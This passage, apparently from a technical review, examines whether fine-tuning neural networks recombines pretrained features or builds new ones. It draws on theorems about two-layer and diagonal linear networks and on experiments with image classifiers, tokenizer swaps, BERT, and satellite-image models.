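The proof assumes that the output layer trains much faster than the hidden layer. In the limit, the output weights are always at their best values for the current hidden neurons. Two things follow, both because doubling a neuron's length and halving its output weight leaves the network's output unchanged.

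First, training changes the direction of each neuron's input weight vector but not its length. Lengthening the vector has the same effect on the error as raising the neuron's output weight, which is already at its best value, so the gradient has no component along the vector.

Second, short neurons turn faster. To contribute as much as a neuron of length 1, a neuron of length α needs an output weight 1/α times as large. The gradient on a neuron is proportional to its output weight, so it also grows by a factor of 1/α. And the same small movement turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one, which contributes another factor of 1/α. The result is

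turning speed ∝ 1 / (length of the neuron)².

If the old neurons have length 1 and the spare has length 0.01, this factor is 10,000 times larger for the spare. In the limit as α approaches zero, only the spare turns, and the old neurons stay as they were after pretraining.

It remains to show that the spare turns the right way. Boursier and Flammarion track how much of it points along v and how much points along the old features, and prove that the first part grows much faster than the second. Progress is slow to begin with. A neuron pointing in a random direction is of little use, so its contribution starts at only about 1/m of its final size, and it needs a time proportional to m to get going. After that, it closes in on the missing feature exponentially:

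cosine(s, v) ≥ 1 − e^(−c(t − Cm)) for t ≥ Cm,

where t is training time and c and C are constants. A cosine of 1 means that the spare neuron points exactly along v.

The same bound holds with a limited number of examples, as long as that number is at least proportional to d. A network that starts from random weights must find all m + 1 directions, each made up of d numbers, so it needs on the order of m·d examples or more. With d = 500 and m = 20, the missing feature amounts to 500 unknown numbers and the whole hidden layer to 10,500. Boursier and Flammarion ran an experiment of this size with 4,000 examples. The network with random starting weights fitted those examples almost perfectly, but its error on new ones was much larger than that of any pretrained network. Pretraining therefore made it possible to learn the new feature from data that would otherwise have been too scarce, in addition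 to speeding up the search.

The number of examples does not formally depend on m, but the theorem also requires d to be at least proportional to m², because the spare neuron can get stuck in a wrong direction if it starts too close to the old features. A random unit vector has a component of length about √(m/d) in the span of the m old features, and the proof requires this length to be at most about 1/√m. A model with many old features therefore needs a wide input, which requires more examples.

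### Why the training method mattered

In the same experiment, Boursier and Flammarion compared several ways of fine-tuning the pretrained network, using random feature directions instead of exactly perpendicular ones. The simplest method, linear probing, freezes the hidden layer and trains only the output weights. Its error levelled off well above zero because it cannot represent the new feature.

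Ordinary fine-tuning, with one learning rate for both layers, brought the training error close to zero, partly by shifting the old neurons. But its error on new examples rose as training went on, and it did not clearly learn the new feature. Even a small shift in a neuron, to a cosine of about 0.997 with its original direction, made the predictions noticeably worse.

A popular compromise is to do linear probing first and then fine-tune the whole network. Fitting the output layer first is meant to make the gradients reaching the layers below smaller and less disruptive. But in this setting, linear probing finds the wrong output weights. ReLU outputs are never negative, so even features in perpendicular directions have correlated outputs, and the old features can partly compensate for the missing one. With 20 perpendicular features, the paper's formulas give about 1.04 as the best output weights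 for the old neurons, although the correct value is 1. Once the hidden layer starts to train, the output weights have to decrease again, and the old neurons shift with them. The compromise gave good results at first, but the network had not yet learned the new feature when its test error was lowest, and training had damaged the old features by the time it had partly learned the new one.

Two methods learned the new feature and left the old ones almost intact. One used a learning rate of 0.01 for the output layer and 0.00001 for the hidden layer, which approximates the theorem's assumption. The other penalised the hidden weights for moving away from their pretrained values. This penalty barely restricts a spare neuron whose weights are near zero, because a tiny change can point them in any direction. Both methods needed many more passes through the data than the other methods.

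This result is strong evidence against the claim that fine-tuning cannot build a first-layer feature. It is weaker evidence about what fine-tuning usually does, because the method that succeeded is not the default one, and the default method mostly failed with the same data. Howard and Ruder gave lower layers smaller learning rates to protect what those layers had learned, yet here a much larger gap between the rates lets the lower layer learn something new.

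The proof covers a network with two layers, perpendicular features and a single new feature. It also requires the spare neuron to start with very small weights, which shows how much the scale of the starting weights can matter. In a further experiment that relaxed some of these conditions, Boursier and Flammarion pretrained a 100-neuron network on 20 features for a million steps, then fine-tuned it on a task that used ten of those features and one new one. The methods ranked in much the same way, but good performance took more examples (8,000 were used) and more training. These results don't show that large language models contain suitable spare neurons. Even in the theorem, fine-tuning adds a feature next to the old ones without rewriting any of them.

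### Damaged images and the first layers

Rewriting early layers is useful when the input itself changes. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, then adapted it to corrupted versions of such photographs using about 1,000 labelled examples. In each run they trained one block of layers and froze the rest, which they call surgical fine-tuning. Training only the first block beat training the whole network by almost 3% on average. This was unexpected because early layers are usually thought to be general and late ones specialised, in which case training the last layers should have worked best.

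The best block to train depended on what had changed. A middle block was best when the classes stayed the same but contained unfamiliar members, such as new kinds of vegetables, and the last layer was best when the researchers swapped the labels, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on. They also tested a larger pretrained model on two changes that occur in practice. On medical images from a new hospital, where the lighting differed, training only the embedding layer at the input gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for the whole network and 90.1% for the last layer. On satellite images from other regions and years, training the last three layers gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for the whole network and 36.0% for the embedding layer.

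Lee, Chen and colleagues explain this by arguing that if only one step in the process that produces the data has changed, only the corresponding part of the network needs to change. A blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog, so the upper layers can go on using the same features, provided the first block learns to recover them from blurred pixels. This rebuilds the early layer in the sense that it changes what the layer extracts, but it doesn't give the model any new concept.

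The same pattern appeared when the model adapted without labels to a stream of test images by making its own predictions more confident. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 67.8% to 75.4% when only the first layer could change, and to 69.7% when every layer could. On a corrupted version of ImageNet, adapting every layer reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while adapting only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

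Most of surgical fine-tuning's advantage over full fine-tuning came from having few examples. The advantage narrowed as the number of examples grew, and it was smaller with a different training algorithm. Training every layer also lets the first block change, but it gives the network many other ways to fit 1,000 images, some of which don't generalise. The experiment shows where a change is most useful, but not that the first block changes most when all the blocks are trained.

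Results on language encoders are less informative about early layers. In *On Surgical Fine-tuning for Language Encoders* (2023), Lodha, Belapurkar and colleagues applied the idea to BERT. They used 100 examples from each task to estimate each layer's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. Then they fine-tuned only the one to five highest-scoring layers. On nearly all the tasks in two standard collections, this came within about 5% of fine-tuning the whole model, and on two tasks it did better. It did worse on some tasks that require deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

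The highest-scoring layers differed from task to task, as with the images. But none of the tasks involved corrupted text, such as text full of spelling mistakes, so the study does not repeat the test in which early layers scored highest. Lodha and colleagues suggest that their method copes well with changes of subject and context but badly with changes in language over time. This is speculative, because they assigned the tasks to these categories by judgement and did not vary the text in a controlled way. The study does support the claim that most of BERT's layers need not change for most of these tasks.

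### Giving a language model a new tokenizer

Changing the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, is a closer counterpart to damaging an image. Many tokens then have no learned vector yet, and the same sentence reaches the first layer in different pieces and at different positions. Engineers make this change to save computation. For example, Llama's tokenizer uses about a third more tokens on program code than one designed for code.

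Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024), in *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation*, tested whether a language model can adapt to a new tokenizer without changing its internal layers. They took a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, replaced its tokenizer and trained it on 500 billion tokens, mostly code. To set the starting vector for each new token, they split the token with the old tokenizer and averaged the vectors of the pieces. In some runs they froze everything except the token vectors and the output layer, either for the first 100 billion tokens or for all 500 billion. They tested the models on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They measured pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct.

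| Starting weights and training | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, old tokenizer, all weights trained | 22.8% | 68.6% | 30.1% |
| Pretrained, new tokenizer, all weights trained | 22.2% | 68.7% | 29.8% |
| Pretrained, new tokenizer, body frozen for 100 billion tokens | 21.3% | 67.5% | 28.5% |
| Pretrained, new tokenizer, body frozen for 500 billion tokens | 17.8% | 59.7% | 24.5% |
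| Random, new tokenizer, all weights trained | 18.2% | 58.7% | 24.6% |

The new tokenizer made almost no difference when all the weights could train. But when the body stayed frozen throughout, the pretrained model did only about as well on these measures as a model trained from random weights on the same number of tokens, even though the frozen body still contained everything it had learned in pretraining.

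Part of this loss arose because a frozen body cannot learn more about programming, whichever tokenizer it uses. The frozen model probably started from one already trained on 500 billion tokens of code, since the scores for full training match those of runs that did. A model of that kind scored 20.5% on HumanEval, and another 500 billion tokens with the old tokenizer raised this to 22.8%, so there was more to learn. But the frozen model ended at 17.8%, below its likely starting point. This suggests that even after very long training, the new token vectors could not fully replace the input the old layers had been getting.

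The result therefore supports the claim that something inside the model has to change for full performance, but it doesn't show which layers. Dagan and colleagues froze all 48 together, and the gain from unfreezing them might have come from the first few, the last few or all of them. A run with only the early layers unfrozen would help to answer this. A run that froze the body but kept the old tokenizer would also be useful.

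A model with a new tokenizer also needed about 50 billion tokens of training to catch up with one that had kept its old tokenizer, and it was still well behind after 5 billion. Many fine-tuning datasets are thousands of times smaller than 50 billion tokens. But with full training, a pretrained model with a new tokenizer outperformed one that started from random weights, so it had evidently reused much of what it had learned in pretraining.

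More recent work makes the recombination view look more plausible. In *TokAlign++*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) treat the old and new vocabularies as two languages and build a dictionary between them. They first compute a vector for every token based on which tokens appear near it in a large body of text. Then they align the two sets of vectors, as translation researchers do for words, and give each new token the trained parameters of its closest old counterpart. For example, the new token for "legend" gets the parameters of the old token for "legend", and a Chinese token meaning "frequency" gets those of "Hz".

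They tested this on Pythia, a family of open models, by replacing its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens with the 256,000 tokens of Google's Gemma. Only about 6% of the tokens overlap. Before any training with the new vocabulary, the 1-billion-parameter model kept 92% of its original average score on six multiple-choice tests. That figure overstates how much ability it kept, because random guessing would score about 37.5% on those tests. The model kept roughly 70% of its original advantage over guessing. That is still a lot for a model with an unchanged body and a vocabulary assembled from a dictionary, so most of the old features must have kept working.

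Next, Li and colleagues trained the model for 1,000 steps on a total of 2 billion tokens. They trained only the token vectors and the output layer for the first half, then everything for the second half. This restored about 98% of the original scores. They also varied how long the other layers stayed frozen, and got the best results with 50 or 60% of the training. At two of the model sizes, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, keeping those layers frozen throughout worked better than never freezing them. Li and colleagues suggest that if everything trains from the start, the newly assigned token vectors send misleading gradients into well-trained layers.

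This is compatible with the finding that freezing the body hurts, because the two experiments had different budgets and aims. Li and colleagues trained on 2 billion tokens to recover old abilities, starting from carefully matched vectors. Dagan and colleagues started from cruder vectors and trained on 500 billion tokens to get the best possible programming model. With a good match and a small budget, most of the repair can happen in the token vectors, and the body contributes later and less. In a long training run, a frozen body becomes the main limit on performance. The best schedule in both experiments eventually allowed the body to change.

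Changing a model to read raw bytes would demand much more of the early layers. A byte-level vocabulary has only 256 entries, and Dagan and colleagues found that English text takes 3.8 times as many tokens with it as with Llama's tokenizer. Matching old tokens to new ones wouldn't help much, because no single letter corresponds to "legend". Something between the input and the old features has to assemble the letters into words. Even a moderate reduction in vocabulary size hurt the results of TokAlign++, which recovered a smaller share of Pythia's scores (about 96%) when the new vocabulary had 32,000 tokens instead of 50,000.

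### Relearning the upper layers

Researchers can also test what fine-tuning can build by destroying part of a pretrained model and seeing whether fine-tuning restores it. Fadlon and Bar (2026), in *How Much Pretraining Does Structured Data Need?*, did this with two models of about a billion parameters each, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family. They kept the pretrained token vectors and lowest layers, and replaced the weights of all the layers above with random numbers that had the same spread as the originals. Then they fine-tuned each damaged model on a classification task.

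Three of the tasks used ordinary text, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The other five used tables. Fadlon and Bar wrote out each row as a sentence, giving, for example, a patient's age, sex and blood pressure, and asked the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient had heart disease.

On the tables, keeping one or two pretrained layers was generally enough to match the intact model. On the text tasks, accuracy improved gradually with each additional pretrained layer, although the gains levelled off sooner for sorting questions by type. Replacing every layer with random weights reduced performance on the tables only slightly when the model could train on the full dataset. With only 128 to 512 examples, pretraining gave a modest but consistent advantage there, which mostly disappeared above about 1,000 examples. On the text tasks, the pretrained model remained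 clearly ahead even on the largest dataset, which has about 549,000 sentence pairs.

The results on tables are weaker evidence than they first appear that fine-tuning rebuilt up to fifteen layers from nothing, because the upper layers may have had very little to relearn. Fadlon and Bar removed all the layers above the first, connected that layer directly to the output and fine-tuned what was left. It performed about as well as the full model. A probe on the intact pretrained model could also predict the answers from the first layers about as well as from the last. One of the five tasks, on Californian house prices, was so easy in this form that a fine-tuned model made no ranking errors, which leaves no room for pretraining to help.

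When the researchers kept the lowest layers and randomised the rest, any new features had to form above the layers they kept. This experiment therefore does not show fine-tuning rewriting early layers, and the quick levelling-off on tables suggests that those layers were already good enough. The runs in which every layer started at random do show that gradient descent can train a first layer on a fairly small dataset. However, a pretrained first layer is a different starting point, and fine-tuning may leave a good one unchanged even if the model could have learned another.

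The text results fit the rebuilding view less well. If fine-tuning could easily build whatever a task needs, half a million examples should have made up for random upper layers, and they didn't. Both models were small and all the tasks were classification, so results might differ for larger models or other kinds of task. Still, building one missing feature, as in the theorem, is very different from replacing what many layers have learned from terabytes of text.

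### Models of satellite images

Outside language, some pretrained models change a great deal during fine-tuning, with much of the change in their early layers. In *Reuse or Relearn?*, Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) compared models pretrained on satellite data with CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were pretrained mainly on ordinary images. They fine-tuned each model on tasks from its own field, such as mapping crops or recognising flowers, and measured how much of the original weights remained.

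Their main measure uses the same decomposition as TinyLoRA, W = UΣVᵀ. They take the k = 32 most important directions before fine-tuning (U and V) and after it (U′ and V′) and calculate the overlap:

overlap = ½ · ( ‖UᵀU′‖² + ‖VᵀV′‖² ) / k.

The overlap is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they have nothing in common. The average was about 0.99 for the ordinary image models and about 0.54 for the satellite models. The weights changed by about 5% of their original size in the ordinary image models, but in the satellite models they changed by nearly half on three of the benchmarks and by more on a fourth.

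To check whether the satellite tasks were harder, Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned both groups on the same two satellite tasks with the same training procedure, using only the red, green and blue channels. DINOv3 kept more of its original directions than any satellite model (0.97 on one task and 0.76 on the other) and was also the most accurate, by 7 to 10 points. But its predecessor, DINOv2, kept fewer than any of them, so neither the task nor the type of pretraining images can fully explain the difference. Turkoglu and colleagues think that stronger pretraining gives a model more reusable features. This is plausible, but the two DINO versions also differ in several other ways.

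The most interesting result for the rebuilding view is that the early and middle layers of the satellite models generally changed most, while the layers near the output kept more of their structure. Merchant and colleagues found the opposite in BERT, but the two results aren't exactly comparable. They compared activations, which pick up the effects of changes in all the layers below, whereas the overlap compares the weights of one layer at a time. The overlap in weights did correlate closely with CKA, at 0.92, but only five satellite models on one task were compared.

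A similar example to the corrupted photographs comes from CROMA, a satellite model with separate encoders for optical and radar images. When researchers fine-tuned the optical encoder to detect deforestation in radar images, it matched the radar encoder's score, and its early and middle layers changed substantially. When they fine-tuned the radar encoder to detect marine pollution in optical images, it kept more of its structure but scored only 40.7, compared with 63.6 for the optical encoder. A model can evidently keep its old features either because they suit the task or because it has failed to learn better ones.

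The study also gives some evidence on whether all this change was necessary. Turkoglu and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with a method that adjusts only the strengths in Σ and leaves the directions in U and V fixed, which is close to pure recombination within a single weight matrix. On a crop-classification benchmark, this method scored 18 points lower than full fine-tuning, averaged over seven models, while LoRA, which can add new directions, scored only about 4 points lower. The original directions therefore seem to have been insufficient for this task, though the researchers used fixed training settings and better tuning might have narrowed the gap. On the deforestation task, however, the fixed-direction method averaged 54.8 and full fine-tuning 53.4. The models could therefore have done at least as well on this task without the extensive changes made by full fine-tuning, which left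 an overlap of only about 0.54 with the original weights.

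## The case that the answer depends on the starting weights and the task

According to the third view, reusing old features and learning new ones are two outcomes of the same process, gradient descent from weights that already do something useful. Which outcome dominates depends on how large those weights are, how their size varies from layer to layer, and how much the new task has in common with the old one. Some of the evidence for the first two views already points towards this one. On the same satellite tasks, DINOv3 kept far more of its old structure than DINOv2, and in the experiments on surgical fine-tuning, the best layers to train depended on what had changed in the data.

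The view that the answer depends on the starting weights and the task is useful only if people can use it to predict which outcome to expect. Its supporters have therefore studied networks simple enough to solve exactly.

### One pair of weights per feature

Their main model is the diagonal linear network. In an ordinary two-layer network, every hidden neuron reads every input. In a diagonal one, each input has a hidden neuron to itself, with a first-layer weight w and an output weight v, and the network adds up v·w·x over all the inputs x. Each input plays the part of a feature. The weight w determines how strongly the first layer passes the feature on, and v how strongly the readout uses it. Each feature actually has two such pairs, one that adds and one that subtracts, so its overall coefficient is

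β = v₊w₊ − v₋w₋.

This lets the network start with an output of zero without setting all its weights to zero.

Such a network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, like linear regression. But gradient descent changes v and w instead of β, which makes the training nonlinear. The gradient on v is proportional to w, and vice versa, so the network learns quickly from a feature with large weights, while tiny weights hardly move until they have grown. The network can be lazy or rich depending on the size of its starting weights, and theorists can still work out where training ends.

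The difference matters when more than one solution fits the data. Suppose the only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and the target 2. Any coefficients with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fit it. Gradient descent from large starting weights arrives at the solution with the smallest sum of squares, β₁ = 0.8 and β₂ = 0.4, which uses both features. Gradient descent from very small starting weights approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, which uses only one. Training behaves as if it minimized a penalty on the coefficients among the solutions that fit, although the training objective contains no penalty.

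### Choosing among old features

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, worked out how this implicit penalty changes when the network has already learned another task. They assumed that pretraining starts from vanishingly small weights and fits its data perfectly. Before fine-tuning, they reset the output weights to a fixed value.

The penalty then differs between old and new features. For a feature that was strong in pretraining, the penalty on a coefficient β is roughly β²/|β_pre|, where β_pre is its coefficient after pretraining. This penalty is smaller for features that were stronger, and it is smaller when the model uses several such features a little than when it uses one of them a lot. For a feature that pretraining left near zero, the penalty is roughly proportional to |β|, which favours solutions with few new features.

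To test this, Lippl and Lindsey trained networks with 1,000 inputs. Of these, 40 mattered in pretraining and 40 in fine-tuning, and 20 or 30 mattered in both. Fine-tuned networks generalised better than networks trained from scratch, so they had used the shared features. They also did better than networks in which only the output weights were trained, so they had learned some of the features that mattered only in fine-tuning.

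In an intermediate case, the new task needs only a few of the features that pretraining supplied. The best approach is then to use only the old features, and as few of them as possible, which Lippl and Lindsey call nested feature selection. Their diagonal networks did not do this by default, but did when the researchers multiplied all the weights by a factor below 1 between pretraining and fine-tuning. Small networks of ordinary ReLU neurons did it without rescaling. Lippl and Lindsey acknowledge that they saw the ReLU result before they derived the penalty that explains it, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

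The ReLU networks could also use features that were only similar to the ones they needed. When the directions for the new task had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the old ones, fine-tuning outperformed training from scratch, provided the old and new features had comparable strength. In this theory, a neuron that turns slightly to fit a new task falls between being recombined and being rebuilt, and the difficulty of the change depends on how far the neuron has to turn.

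### What a feature costs

The analysis by Lippl and Lindsey covers one kind of starting point, with very small weights of equal size in both layers. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, extended it to a wide range of starting points. Three numbers describe them:

- c is the overall size of a pair of weights before pretraining, w² + v².
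- λ is the difference in size between the layers, (w² − v²)/c. It runs from −1, where all the weight is in the output layer, to 1, where all of it is in the first layer.
- γ is the value to which the researchers reset the output weights before fine-tuning.

Anguita and colleagues prove that, among all the coefficients that fit the fine-tuning data exactly, gradient descent with very small steps finds those with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for a single feature is

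q_k(β) = (√k/4) · [1 − √(1 + 4β²/k) + (2β/√k)·arcsinh(2β/√k)],

and the number k, which differs from feature to feature, is given by

√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β_pre/c)²)) + γ².

The second formula shows how k depends on pretraining, growing with the pretrained strength β_pre. The first uses k to calculate the resources required, which fall as k grows.

The price reflects how fast each coefficient can grow. As long as the network makes errors, the gradient pushes on each coefficient. If G is the push on a coefficient added up over the whole of fine-tuning, the equations for v and w give

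β = (√k/2) · sinh(2G).

The same total push therefore produces a larger coefficient on a feature with a larger k. The penalty q_k(β) is the sum of the push needed at each step from 0 to β.

When c = 0.01, λ = 0 and γ = 0, √k is about 2.02 for a feature pretrained to strength 1 and is 0.04 for one that pretraining left at zero. The push needed to bring the old feature's coefficient to 1 brings the new one's only to about 0.02. At β = 1, the penalty is about 0.23 for the old feature and 1.81 for the new one, so using the new feature incurs roughly eight times the penalty of reusing the old one.

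A high penalty on a new feature doesn't prevent the network from learning it, because the penalty only determines which of the solutions that fit the data the network chooses. Suppose the only training example contains both the old and the new feature, each with the value 1, and has the target 1. The solution with the smallest penalty gives the old feature a coefficient of 0.98 and the new one 0.02. Suppose a second example is added, in which the old feature is 1, the new one is 0 and the target is 0. Fitting both examples requires a coefficient of 0 for the old feature and 1 for the new one. The network then incurs the full penalty of 1.81, however small the penalty on the old feature was.

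The letter-counting transformers of Jain and colleagues similarly learned the new skill at the higher learning rate once the shortcut no longer fitted every example. In the theorem about the spare neuron, too, the data determine the missing feature and the starting weights make it possible to find.

### Four regimes

Two properties of the penalty help to classify the possible starting points: how fast it rises as a coefficient grows, and how much it falls if the feature was stronger in pretraining. Suppose the penalty is locally proportional to |β|^p / |β_pre|^r. It favours using few features if p is 1 and spreading the solution over many if p is 2. Pretrained strength has no effect on the penalty if r is 0, while doubling that strength halves the penalty if r is 1.

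Ideally, p and r would both equal 1, making p − r equal 0, which would favour a small selection of old features as strongly as possible. Lippl and Lindsey found that p − r always equals 1 in their setting, which rules this combination out. Anguita and colleagues show that p − r lies between 1 and 2 over the whole range of starting points, so the combination remains impossible. More reuse means less selectiveness, and the best compromise depends on the task. Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes.

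| Regime | Approximate penalty | How to reach it | Where it does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | \|β\| | λ near −1, γ near 0 | The tasks share no features |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | β²/\|β_pre\| | c near 0, λ near 1 | The tasks use the same features |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | In between | Intermediate λ, small c and γ | The new task needs a subset of the old features |
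| Lazy, independent of pretraining | β² | Very large c or γ | None of these three cases |

The rich regime that is independent of pretraining resembles the rebuilding view, because the network learns a few features and pretraining barely affects which ones. The lazy regime that depends on pretraining resembles the recombination view. Nested feature selection occurs in the rich regime that depends on pretraining. In the lazy regime that is independent of pretraining, pretraining doesn't help with the new task even if the network did very well at it, because large weights or a large readout make all features about equally easy to use, whether or not pretraining strengthened them.

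Anguita and colleagues derived which regime suits which task from a formula for the error on new data, and confirmed the result by training diagonal networks. In their calculations, 10% of all the features mattered in pretraining. Making λ more negative increased the error when fine-tuning needed all of those same features, but reduced it when fine-tuning needed only a tenth of them, or 1% of all features.

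The effect of λ also depends on the quality of pretraining. If the network saw too few pretraining examples to learn its first task properly, a negative λ can help even when both tasks use the same features, because the network still has to correct what it learned. If pretraining was very weak, λ makes little difference. A finding that a model reuses its features can therefore depend on how good those features were, as Turkoglu and colleagues also suspected.

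### Why smaller early layers can help

A negative λ means that the first layer starts out smaller than the readout. If c stays at 0.01 and γ at 0 but λ drops from 0 to −0.9, each first-layer weight starts about 4.4 times smaller than the output weight it feeds. The penalty for a coefficient of 1 is then about 1.04 on the feature pretrained to strength 1 and 2.95 on an unlearned one. The penalty is still smaller for reuse, but by a factor of 2.8 instead of 8.

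The network also becomes more selective among its old features. Suppose two of them are equally strong, and the network can use either one with a coefficient of 1 or both with coefficients of 0.5. Using both reduces the total penalty by 48% when λ = 0 but by only 29% when λ = −0.9, so less evidence in the data is needed for the network to favor a single feature.

The difference comes from the size of the first-layer weights when fine-tuning begins. With λ = 0, the first-layer weight is about 1.0 for the pretrained feature and 0.14 for a feature not learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning can then rely almost entirely on changing the old feature's output weight, and its first-layer weight need not change much. With λ = −0.9, the two first-layer weights are 0.32 and 0.045. The old feature's weight is still about seven times larger, but it now has to grow as well. A feature's first-layer and output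 weights speed up each other's growth, so the most useful features outgrow the rest. The network can therefore refine its old features while keeping its advantage in using them.

Anguita and colleagues describe this as the first layer staying comparatively small through pretraining. In the worked example, that is true only after they replace the first-layer weights of both pathways with the sum of the two, which makes the network's output zero before fine-tuning. With λ = 0, pretraining leaves about 1.0 in the adding pathway and 0.005 in the subtracting one, so their sum is also about 1.0. With λ = −0.9, the large output weights push the subtracting pathway's first-layer weight below zero, and pretraining ends with about 0.84 and −0.53. Neither is small, but their sum is 0.32. Much of the reduction therefore comes from a cancellation that has no counterpart in ordinary fine-tuning. The exact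 theory doesn't guarantee that the effect will carry over to realistic networks, so tests on them are more important.

### Tests on image networks and a small transformer

Lippl and Lindsey tested their ideas on ResNet-18, a standard image network, and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They pretrained the network on 98 classes and fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart. Shrinking all the weights before fine-tuning improved accuracy and produced the pattern expected from nested feature selection. The activations occupied fewer dimensions after fine-tuning than before, and nearly all of these dimensions were already in use after pretraining.

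A vision transformer, which processes image patches much as a language model processes tokens, instead lost accuracy when its weights were made smaller or larger before fine-tuning. It already showed signs of nested feature selection at its normal scale, and shrinking the weights made it share fewer dimensions with the pretrained network. The right scale may therefore depend on the architecture, and the theory of shallow networks can't predict it.

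Anguita and colleagues used the same split, pretraining on 98 classes and fine-tuning on 2, with the classes chosen at random 50 times. Instead of using λ, they multiplied the starting weights of the input layer and the first three of the four main stages by a factor κ. Networks with κ below 1 generalised better after fine-tuning. Enlarging all the starting weights made results worse, and shrinking the final classification layer after pretraining helped when the number of fine-tuning examples was moderate. All these effects were in the predicted direction. A small κ still helped when they pretrained on 60 classes and fine-tuned on 40, when they used a different training algorithm, and when the new task was to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers, which have less in common with the pretraining images.

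This is fairly good evidence that starting weights affect fine-tuning, but weaker evidence for the explanation. The results for different values of κ were not always in the expected order, though those differences were not statistically significant. The researchers did not control how many features the tasks shared, which should determine whether a small κ helps. ResNets also contain batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each layer, so smaller early weights have little direct effect on what the network computes, but each training step changes them by a larger proportion. A small κ could therefore help by making the early layers learn faster, without the cancellation or the exact penalty of the diagonal model.

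The transformer test controlled the relation between the tasks more closely. Anguita and colleagues pretrained a transformer with one hidden layer on modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division, so that 20 + 20 is 7 modulo 33. The model learned to add and to multiply modulo 33, 145 and 194, six tasks in all, for a million steps. They then fine-tuned it for 32,000 steps with one of nine moduli. (The paper describes the fine-tuning task as addition in the text and as multiplication in the caption to the results.)

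Three of the nine moduli were old. Another three, 55, 87 and 97, were new, but their prime factors all divide old moduli. For example, a number's remainder modulo 55 follows from its remainders modulo 5 and 11, and these divide the old moduli 145 and 33. The last three, 49, 127 and 169, shared no prime factors with the old moduli, so the model probably needed some new features for them.

Over 25 runs of each setup, the last group was noticeably harder to learn, as we would expect if the model was reusing features based on the old factors. Shrinking the starting weights of the embedding, the layer that turns numbers into vectors, generally reduced the error. The experiment shows that how related the tasks are and the starting weights both matter in a transformer, but the model was very small and its tasks had an unusually clear structure.

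### What happens without the reset

The analyses by Lippl and Lindsey and by Anguita and colleagues both reset the readout and start fine-tuning from an output of zero. In practice, engineers often add a new readout for a classification task but usually keep the old one when they fine-tune a language model to produce text. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies the case in which the network keeps its pretrained output.

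When the two layers are almost perfectly balanced, the penalty for a coefficient β becomes very simple:

- 0 for an old feature, if β has the same sign as after pretraining
- |β| for a new feature
- 2|β| for an old feature whose sign has to change.

When a network starts from its old predictions, the sign of the old feature matters but, to a first approximation, its strength does not. This makes sense because a feature that used to count for an answer and now counts against it has to be unlearned first. With the reset, strength matters instead of sign.

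This affects how many examples fine-tuning needs. Let d be the number of features, s the number that matter for the new task, and m the number of those that are missing or have the wrong sign. If the data contain no noise and the network has inherited no irrelevant features, Declèves and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to s + m·log(d) is enough. With d = 10,000, s = 100 and m = 5, this expression is about 146. Without any pretraining, m would be 100 and the expression about 1,020. The network can add the five missing features with relatively few examples because it already has the other 95.

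But the penalty is just as weak on old features that are useless for the new task. With noisy data, the guarantee covers only new irrelevant features, so the inherited ones may stay in use. Reuse can therefore persist even when the old features no longer help, because nothing in training discourages it.

In *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) study infinitely wide networks and control separately how strongly features change in pretraining and in fine-tuning. They too conclude that the outcome depends on the amount of data, the similarity of the tasks and the strength of feature learning. In a linear version, pretraining on unlimited data improves results on any new task that overlaps with the old one, as long as feature learning in pretraining is not too strong.

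If a network specialises extremely strongly on the old task, it keeps only the one direction that solved that task. If only the readout is then trained, the error on the new task is 1 − α², however many new examples there are, where α is the alignment between the old and new target directions and 1 means they are the same. With α = 0.5, the error stays at 0.75, whereas a plain linear model trained only on the new task, with half as many examples as input dimensions, would reach 0.5. The specialised network has little left to recombine, so it has to change its features to do well.

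Lauditi and colleagues also found that the order of the tasks matters. Pretraining on a linear function helped a nonlinear network learn the square of that function, but pretraining on a degree-five polynomial did not help it learn a degree-two polynomial, although the two depended on similar directions in the input. Features learned for the harder task interfered with learning the easier one. Consistent with this, *Features are fate* (2024) finds that in deep linear networks, if the old and new tasks share enough of their features, both training the readout alone and fine-tuning the whole network beat training from scratch, especially when there are few new examples.

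In a diagonal linear network, every feature the network could need is already one of its inputs, so learning a new feature means letting more of that input through, as with x3 in the small network. The network can't build a feature like x1·x2 out of two others. This limits how much the exact results about diagonal networks can help answer the question of rebuilding. They describe when a network starts to use an input it had ignored, but give much less information about when it constructs a new feature from several old ones.

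### Where language models fall

Nobody has yet determined which of the four regimes a large language model falls into. That would require knowing which features pretraining made strong, how many of them the new task needs, and how the penalty for using a feature depends on its strength before fine-tuning. These can be read off the weights of a diagonal network, but for a language model even the list of features is uncertain.

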